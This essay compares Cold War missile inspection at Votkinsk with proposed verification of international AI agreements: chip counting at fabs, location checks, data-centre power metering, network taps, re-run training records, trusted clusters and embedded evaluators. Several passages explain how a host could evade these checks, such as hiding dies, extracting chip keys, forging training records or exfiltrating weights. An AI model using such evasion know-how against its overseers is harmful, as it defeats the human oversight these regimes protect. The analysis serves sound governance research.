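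Resident inspectors monitored Votkinsk continuously for 21 years, although it took about 30 people to watch a single gate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of fabs and data centres as deployable now, but adds that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The last claim is true of occasional visits but seems mistaken for resident inspectors.

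### Following an accelerator from the fab

A fab prints many copies of a chip, called dies, on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. In advanced packaging, often at another plant, workers cut up the wafer and mount the working dies beside stacks of fast memory to make AI accelerators. Other companies build the accelerators into servers, which data centres buy.

START I is a better model for this than the INF Treaty, because AI accelerators have many legitimate uses and a treaty would more likely limit their number or location than ban them outright. Applied to chips, START I's count at the gate and its later checks would look roughly like this:

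| | Mobile missile under START I | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Item counted | Missile in its canister | Wafer at the fab, then the finished accelerator |
| Plant that few can replace | Final assembly at Votkinsk | Leading fabs and advanced packaging plants |
| Gate | One portal for every large load | Every exit |
| Declaration | Type and number, at least 30 minutes before departure | Type and quantity in each shipment |
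| Serial number | On the canister and the first stage | In the chip, preferably protected by a secret key |
| Later check | At the missile base | At the data centre |

Few enough plants make advanced AI chips for this kind of monitoring to be feasible. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a set of notes on a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. A secret plant would be hard to equip, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns.

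But Votkinsk was both hard to replace and the site of final assembly. For chips, the plant that is hard to replace and the plant that does final assembly can be different. If inspectors watched only the fab, they would know how many wafers left but not what became of them. If they watched only the packaging plants, a fab could send wafers to a secret packaging line, much as Votkinsk could have sent single SS-20 stages to a hidden assembly plant. The notes on the draft treaty suggest monitoring memory production, fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly.

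Defective dies would complicate the count. If a packaging plant received 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each and reported that 22% of the dies failed when the true figure was 20%, it could hide 12,000 working dies. Missile plants did not pose this problem because they did not discard such a large share of their missiles. Inspectors at a packaging plant would need to see the rejected dies and watch the plant destroy them.

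Serial numbers could work better on chips than on missiles. A country under START I could have copied a legitimate number onto a hidden missile. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers on chips have the same weakness, but a chip can also hold a private key, a secret number that never leaves it. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public record. A cheater would have to extract the key as well as copy the serial number. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state.

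At the data centre, inspectors could pick identifiers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. Baker gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one diverted chip as log(0.1) / log(1 − *M*/*N*), where *M* is the number of chips a cheat needs and *N* is the total. With 10,000 diverted chips among an assumed 20 million, this comes to about 4,600 checks. In Baker's own example, which uses a deliberately huge total of 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would need to make 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year.

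This would detect an owner who declared chips and then moved them, but it would miss chips that never got onto the list. Inspectors at the factory gate would have to catch those.

### Seven boxes in a van

Portal monitoring was manageable because missiles were big. Even at Magna, the inspectors could ignore any cargo shorter than 3.25 metres.

A fab's product is much smaller than a missile. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, and a large AI die takes up around 800. That is enough area for 88 dies, but the round edge cuts through many of them, leaving a little over 60 whole ones. The industry's standard sealed carrier holds 25 wafers, or about 1,500 large dies. Some of these will be defective and some accelerators use two dies, so a carrier yields fewer accelerators than dies.

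Each wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a full carrier holds a little over three kilograms of wafers, and one person can lift it. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. At one die per accelerator, seven carriers hold enough dies for 10,000 chips. The carriers would fit in a van, or one person could carry them out through a staff door one at a time.

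A size threshold would therefore be useless. Inspectors would have to watch every exit and look into every vehicle and bag, more like airport security than the gate at Votkinsk. They would also have to conduct searches at each of the extra pedestrian exits that START I allowed.

A declared box would also be harder to check. Inspectors who knew the weight of the empty carrier could weigh it loaded and work out how many wafers it held, but a wafer of phone chips weighs about the same as a wafer of AI dies. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to open the carrier, either in a clean enclosure at the gate or inside the plant, because dust can ruin the wafers.

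Once the carrier is open, a wafer of phone processors is easy to tell from a wafer of large AI dies. A phone processor has an area of roughly 100 square millimetres, so a wafer holds more than 600 of them, compared with about 60 large AI dies. A camera could measure the spacing of the dies without recording their circuits. This is much easier than finding a 20-centimetre difference on an SS-25, but it would be harder if a designer split an accelerator into many small dies and joined them during packaging.

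Packaging plants look like a better place for the main count. The finished accelerator is still small, but its large amount of fast memory distinguishes it from other chips, according to the notes on the draft treaty, and inspectors could read its identifier electronically. Whole servers would be easier to count, since a rack of them can weigh more than a tonne. But there are more server factories than packaging plants, and several companies would already have handled the accelerators by then.

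The easiest way to reduce the searching would be to put meters on the chip-making machines, as Baker suggests, but someone would have to go inside the fab to install and inspect them. The missile arrangement was acceptable largely because inspectors stayed outside the plant, so a fab's owner would have to accept either more intrusion than there was at Votkinsk or much more searching at the exits.

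### Chips that are already out

Inspectors at a new gate can count only what leaves after they arrive. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that millions of AI-relevant chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody tracked them centrally. They proposed a registry in which owners would list their chips, say where each one is and report every sale. Governments would use inspections, company records and intelligence to find any chips that owners don't list.

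START I had the same problem with missiles built before the monitors arrived. But chips should become obsolete faster than missiles, within a few years according to the draft treaty notes. If output doubled every year, chips more than three years old would make up only an eighth of all chips ever made.

Waiting is still risky, since old chips can do useful work and more efficient training methods could reduce the number a violator needs. Scher and Thiergart also worry that groups of around 5,000 chips in separate places could jointly carry out a large training run. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting older chips or phasing them out, but either would require finding them first. A count at the gate would therefore take several years to become useful, which is a reason to start before a treaty depends on it.

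### A gate in Taiwan

The United States and the Soviet Union each monitored a plant that belonged to the other. An agreement between the United States and China would depend mainly on plants in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and neither country recognises as a state, so Taiwan could not easily sign as an equal party. Chinese inspectors living beside Taiwan's most valuable factories would alarm many people there, and a count made only by Americans would hardly satisfy Beijing.

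Pavlograd is the nearest precedent for a plant in a third country, because Americans monitored it after Ukraine had become independent. But Ukraine became a party to START I, and the plant was left over from the Soviet arsenal. TSMC's fabs are active commercial plants that make chips for customers in many countries.

An international inspectorate could avoid this problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and that mutual inspections among hundreds of countries would be too hard to coordinate. The inspectorate could staff the Taiwanese sites with people who are neither American nor Chinese. Hiring would be difficult because, by their estimate, inspectors at existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Counting chips at a gate would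 require fewer of these engineers than judging what an AI system can do.

MIRI's technical governance team argues instead that an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, fabs and cloud access. Under the draft treaty notes, only members could buy chips and chip-making equipment, which would give countries an incentive to join. This could persuade countries that import all their chips, but it is less convincing for China, which has its own chipmakers and would have more reason to expand them if the alternative were buying chips on its rivals' terms.

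The United States and China could also each let the other monitor a plant on its own territory, as the Americans did at Magna. Reciprocity might make the politics easier, but monitors would still need to count the chips leaving Taiwan.

### What a fab would reveal

Monitoring a chip plant from its gate would protect secrets fairly well, because inspectors would not see the machines, recipes or defects inside. They would learn how many wafers of each type left and when, which customers might not want competitors to know. A chip agreement would need a stricter secrecy rule than the INF Treaty's, because a leak could move share prices.

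Companies that fear losing trade secrets can stop a treaty. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. The paper recommends limiting data centre inspections to the largest clusters and, for example, to randomly chosen chips or racks. Under a similar limit at a fab, inspectors would open only a random sample of carriers.

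CargoScan showed only part of a missile. Similarly, a camera at a fab's gate could record the outline of the dies and discard the rest, and the host could check the camera before anyone used it. To avoid a repeat of the 1990 dispute, the two sides would need to agree before the first shipment on who keeps the data.

### Smuggling, location checks and the Chip Security Act

Missiles from Votkinsk went to a customer that the Soviet government controlled, but an AI accelerator can pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company in three countries, and much of the known smuggling happens along that route. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, one $100 million deal would buy about 3,300 accelerators,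 and eight would buy about 27,000. Rounds was promoting his own bill, but the figures would matter even if they were too high by half.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and a case from November 2025 involved routes through Thailand and Malaysia (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). A gate count would have given investigators a total to compare with the chips that owners could show them, but it could not have stopped these shipments, because the chips had left the plant legally.

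A location check could narrow the search without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip that answered a server in Singapore that quickly could not be in mainland China. Delaying the reply only makes a chip look further away, so to fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server. Scher and Thiergart rated this method highly feasible in 2024 but expected it to take two to four years.

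The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some such protection for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable, relying on a release from a House committee on China, wrote that the bill makes location verification mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it does not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shut-off, and that existing security practices can count toward compliance.

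The committee's text supports the Korean report. It lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable mechanisms, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman, who has no legal experience, reads the text as letting the Commerce Department choose one of about four mechanisms, and objects that owners could prepare for a periodic visit. The objection is sound, and START I partly addressed this problem by requiring missiles to stay in place until the inspectors arrived.

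The chip industry questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. But at the end of November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for American government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, but it does not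 show that the software would work against a government determined to deceive it.

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package or published its final text. Eastland describes the act's requirement as a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism. Two companion measures would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chip-making tools. In May the Senate had separately passed Rounds's bill, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information brings in.

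The Chip Security Act could produce part of the registry that Scher and Thiergart proposed, but it is an export control and gives China no right to check anything. The committee's text covers chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it would leave out accelerators that stay in the United States, which a treaty partner would also want counted. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, so chips exported before late 2027 might leave without the required protections.

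## 2025 to 2026: resident inspectors at AI data centres

Counting accelerators at the factory shows how many exist. A treaty might also limit how people use them, for example by capping the size of a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or by requiring safety tests before a company releases a model. To check such rules, inspectors would have to go to the data centres where the accelerators run. Under an arrangement like the one at Votkinsk, they would live beside the site and stay out of the building.

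### What inspectors could learn from outside

Gate monitoring suits a data centre better than a fab, because the chips arrive inside heavy equipment. An eight-accelerator server of the H100 generation weighs about 130 kilograms. Ten thousand accelerators, the low end of Baker's range for a serious violation, would fill 1,250 servers weighing more than 160 tonnes in total. Inspectors at the loading bay could count the servers in and out and read the chips' identifiers electronically. Repairs would be the weak point, because accelerators fail regularly and a technician could carry a bare one out in a rucksack. The inspectors would therefore need a record of every replacement and the right to search bags.

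Inspectors could also measure electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. A meter on the supply line would show whether a declared cluster was idle or heavily used, and whether the site was using more power than its declared chips would require. If the host ran its own gas turbines inside the fence, the inspectors would have to meter those too.

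Building a new hall is hard to hide because it takes transformers, chillers and months of construction. Satellites can see much of this, and resident inspectors at the gate would see the deliveries. The IAEA goes further with nuclear plants, checking their design during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or piping. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four colleagues suggest the same for data centres. Inspectors would have to go inside, but only before the site held any secrets.

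Power readings give a little information about the kind of work a data centre is doing. Thousands of chips training one model work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, whereas the load from serving customers follows demand. Baker and colleagues think such measurements might distinguish developing a model from running one, but consider them too coarse to check compliance with a rule about a specific model. An operator could also give idle chips meaningless work to even out power use.

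### Where the missile case stops fitting

A training run produces a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 10 gigabits a second, the file can be sent off site in about 13 minutes, and large data centres have much faster connections. It also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

Inspectors could try to treat the cable as another exit and cap the rate at which data leaves through it. A site that only trains models has little to send out, and at one megabit a second the terabyte of weights would take about three months to send. The cap fails at a site that serves customers. If 10,000 accelerators each produce 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at four bytes a token, the site needs to send four megabytes a second of legitimate traffic. An operator who used all of that capacity to send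 out weights instead would finish in about three days.

An even larger difference is that a missile has to leave the plant to be useful, while a model can be used without leaving the data centre. A company or an army can write software, design weapons or do further AI research with a model running on the same chips that trained it, and only the model's answers would pass through the gate. Missiles also leave a plant one at a time, while a developer can copy a model and keep the original.

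Monitoring from outside the building could support a rule on how many chips a site has and roughly how heavily they are used, but not a rule on what they compute. For that, inspectors need evidence from inside, and most research since 2023 has been about how to get it without revealing the model.

### Records that an inspector can re-run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early scheme of this kind. (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind.) It had three parts:

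1. Software built into each accelerator occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it arrived at those weights.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked ones.

The scheme covered only large quantities of specialised chips, not consumer devices. Shavit also wanted to let developers keep their models, data and training settings private.

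The proof in the second part relies on re-running samples of the training, which researchers call proof-of-learning. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights. For each checkpoint it gives the inspectors a hash, a short code that reveals nothing about the file but would change if the file did. Later the inspectors pick a stretch of the run at random. The developer gives the checkpoint from the start of that stretch, with the data and code, to a computer that both sides trust. The computer repeats the stretch, and the result should match the next checkpoint. Each stretch has to begin where the previous one ended, so a made-up history has to include at least one stretch that fails this test.

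If a run has 10,000 stretches and the developer faked 5% of them, 45 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one fake, since 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.1. Those checks repeat less than half a percent of the original computation. If only 1% were fake, the same chance would require about 230 checks.

The difficult part is matching the re-run to the recorded checkpoint. Chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, so the rounding differs slightly each time, and an honest re-run ends close to the checkpoint but not exactly on it. The inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, and a dishonest developer can try to invent records that fall within the tolerance. Baker and colleagues cite 2023 work on this kind of forgery and conclude that the scheme needs further tests against data and code designed to deceive it.

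Re-running shows that a declared training run took place as described, but even with better matching it would not reveal undeclared runs.

### Watching the chips from beside them

Shavit's snapshots work only if the chip reports accurately on itself. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would do so if a state tried to subvert them. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They don't rule the approach out, but much of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers separate devices that inspectors could add to chips already in use.

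A network tap is a device that copies a random sample of the data accelerators constantly exchange during a training run, so that an analyst can compare it with what the declared work should produce. Connections directly between chips are the most informative, but they are proprietary and often part of the chip package, so manufacturers would have to redesign hardware to allow a tap. Taps further out, for example between racks, are easier to fit but capture less information. If the traffic is encrypted, a tap is useful only if the operator shares the key.

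Inspectors can use power and other physical sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtract the computing that the operator declared and the re-runs confirmed. A large remainder suggests an undeclared job.

A site with 100,000 accelerators has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the estimate can be wrong by 10%, the operator could hide 7.2 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips working all month, which is the low end of Baker's threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that this method suits an agreement that can tolerate sizeable errors, and they expect it to weaken as developers learn to train comparable models with less computing.

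Some employees would have to know about a violation at a data centre. Published author lists give an idea of how many: 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview employees using a narrow list of agreed questions. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read what their employer had declared, meet inspectors in person at regular intervals and receive a reward for reporting a violation.

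Governments could set up interviews much sooner than taps. Neither the INF Treaty nor START I gave the inspectors at the gate anything like these interviews, and it is very uncertain how well interviews would work. A state could restrict the secret to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Baker and colleagues also warn that as AI systems take over engineering work, fewer people will know what a data centre is doing.

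### The CargoScan problem again

With any of these instruments, a government would have a rival's machine examining its most secret product, as the Soviet managers at Votkinsk did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines five families of possible agreements. In its account of the report, the initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one country that another is following the rules while keeping the most important secrets of both secure.

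CargoScan came close to this ideal because the secret and the answer were in different parts of the missile, so a blank band could hide the secret without hiding the answer. But to re-run a stretch of training, a computer needs the weights, the code and the data, which is almost everything a developer wants to protect. The safeguard therefore has to limit what information leaves the instrument, rather than what goes into it.

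Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies, secures and runs the machines. The host controls the room around them. It supervises the operators, searches people for storage devices as they leave and blocks radio signals, perhaps by enclosing the whole room in metal. It also lets out only an agreed quantity of data, which for a simple test could be one word, pass or fail. The arrangement is a little like the American compound at Votkinsk, but there Soviet staff always decided how much of a missile the Americans could see inside the American building.

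The Soviet objections of 1990 have fairly close counterparts in this work.

| Issue at Votkinsk | Proposal for a data centre | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of the images | Keep devices off the internet, limit what leaves, and prove that the machine erased its memory | An auditor who follows up a suspicion needs more than a pass or fail |
| Operating procedures | Both sides read the test program before it runs | A host that knows the tests can prepare for them |
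| Other functions of the machine | One simple, public design for both sides; the host scans devices and takes random ones apart | Somebody has to build and check a great many devices |

The inspecting side has the opposite worry, that the host will tamper with a device on its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest using sealed enclosures that show whether they have been opened, and inspecting a random sample. A host veto like the one in START I would leave inspectors at a data centre with very little equipment, because almost any computer can do something other than monitoring.

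One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security chip they had got hold of. Verification devices are simpler than AI accelerators, and designers could build them for security alone, so they may be harder to break. But they would sit for years in a building that belongs to their most capable attacker, which is a harsher test than a commercial product usually faces.

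Publishing a test's design lets both sides look for flaws, but it also shows the host which flaws to exploit. Baker and colleagues lean towards publishing some details and withholding others. That could deter cheating, but the host could hardly examine what was withheld, and unsettled procedures helped start the CargoScan dispute of March 1990.

Human auditors could investigate more flexibly than a fixed program, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues cite Harack and colleagues for one drastic solution, using volunteers who agree to live in physical isolation. Baker's team also considers AI auditors, whose memory the two sides could wipe afterwards, but says it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

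Scher and Thiergart think that many ideal tools are not yet feasible, but that inspectors who can physically enter a data centre can often do the job instead. This is probably right for counting chips, checking seals and comparing the cabling with a plan. It is less persuasive for checking what a server is computing, which an inspector cannot see by standing next to it.

### What anyone has built

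Few of these devices exist in a form that a treaty could use. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues listed the open problems and wrote that most were receiving little or no work. They could identify only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for guarantees built into or beside AI chips, with a further $2–10 million expected in 2025 for similar mechanisms. They recommended running pilots, then having first-rate teams such as intelligence agencies attack the prototypes, and only then starting mass production.

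The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run one relevant pilot with the American AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. They ran safety evaluations confidentially, using chip features that let two parties compute on shared data without showing it to each other. The pilot shows that the method works between cooperating partners, but Baker and colleagues expect that an attacker could break the current versions of these features.

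Two pilots were under way by the middle of 2026, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo. Amodo was building a system that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. It was also working on memory wiping, power analysis and tap design. The start-up Lucid Computing was operating racks of H100 servers as a target for attack. A government-funded team controlled the test plan and was to publish the results, including failures.

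Amodo's post gives no results for either pilot, and both companies have an interest in the field's growth. Lucid's arrangement is still a good model, because the people trying to break the system decide what to test. But a rack holds a few dozen accelerators, and the sites that matter have tens of thousands. CargoScan was late even though its physics was well established, and an agreement on computation would start with less mature technology. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

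In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) goes through the IAEA's instruments one by one to see which could guide AI verification. The IAEA may be a better source of hardware than the missile plants, because it has decades of experience with sealed cameras in buildings owned by governments.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While researchers were still developing devices for rival states, AI companies began to let outsiders in voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for slower development of advanced models. He promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key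 findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture had been running a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that firms in this role should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

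An arrangement announced on 15 October looks more independent. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes its terms for six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees could talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic could not veto publication but could require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

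| | American monitors at Votkinsk | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | A rival government, under a treaty | A nonprofit, by agreement with the company |
| Number | Up to 30, for one gate | Six, for a whole company |
| Place | Outside the plant | Inside, with internal tools |
| Closed to them | The plant's halls | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture |
| Who reads their reports | Their own government and the host | The public, after any redactions |
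| If the host refuses | A dispute between two governments | The company has broken a voluntary promise |

METR's people can see far more than any monitor saw at Votkinsk. They can read internal records, ask an engineer why something happened and notice a risk that no rule mentions. But they are there to judge risk, not to prove a quantity to an adversary. Their access excludes model architecture, which alone would prevent them from repeating a training run, because that requires the model's exact structure. Employee-level access also does not show that a company has no computing elsewhere.

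Their position also depends on the company's goodwill. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluation firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts. The companies were also discussing barring an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once and having employees observe the evaluators at work, much as Soviet escorts observed American inspectors.

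In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with external assessors. Whoever is right, the dispute matters for the personnel methods described above, because interviews and whistleblower programmes only work if staff think it is safe to talk.

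Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison was unfavourable to Anthropic, because those banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, though he considered the arrangement better than nothing. The legal basis is a bigger difference than the headcount. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the Soviet Union could not lawfully expel the whole American team while the treaty lasted, although it could reject individuals.

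For the same reason, embedded evaluators could not replace treaty inspectors. Beijing would have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's findings about an American company, and Washington learns nothing about Chinese laboratories from the arrangement. The evaluators' work could still help negotiators. After a year or two, METR's team should know which internal records are reliable, which ones staff could falsify, and how much an outsider can publish without revealing trade secrets. Negotiators had no experience of that kind when they wrote the portal rules in 1987.

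### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By late November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had not publicly agreed on anything about verification. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments committing to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions inspections.

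Under the incident channel, as with New START's notifications, each government would learn what the other chose to report, but New START also let inspectors compare those reports with the missiles at a base. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for reporting them to each other. A week before the November talks were due to end, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The exchange on testing is the part closest to verification, since inspectors cannot check that a model passed a test until both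 governments accept the test.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

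The methods researchers have proposed so far seem unable to verify human control over strike decisions. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for work that occupies thousands of accelerators for months, but a system that recommends a strike could run on far fewer chips. Power readings and network taps also would not show whether an officer really considered the recommendation or merely pressed a button. Interviews and intelligence might reveal something, but armed forces are very unlikely to let a rival question their staff.

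Meanwhile both governments were tightening control over the hardware. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He could be right about 2026, though relations can change within a few years. American inspectors were living in Votkinsk five years after Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in 1983, but by then Moscow had changed both its leader and its policy on inspection.
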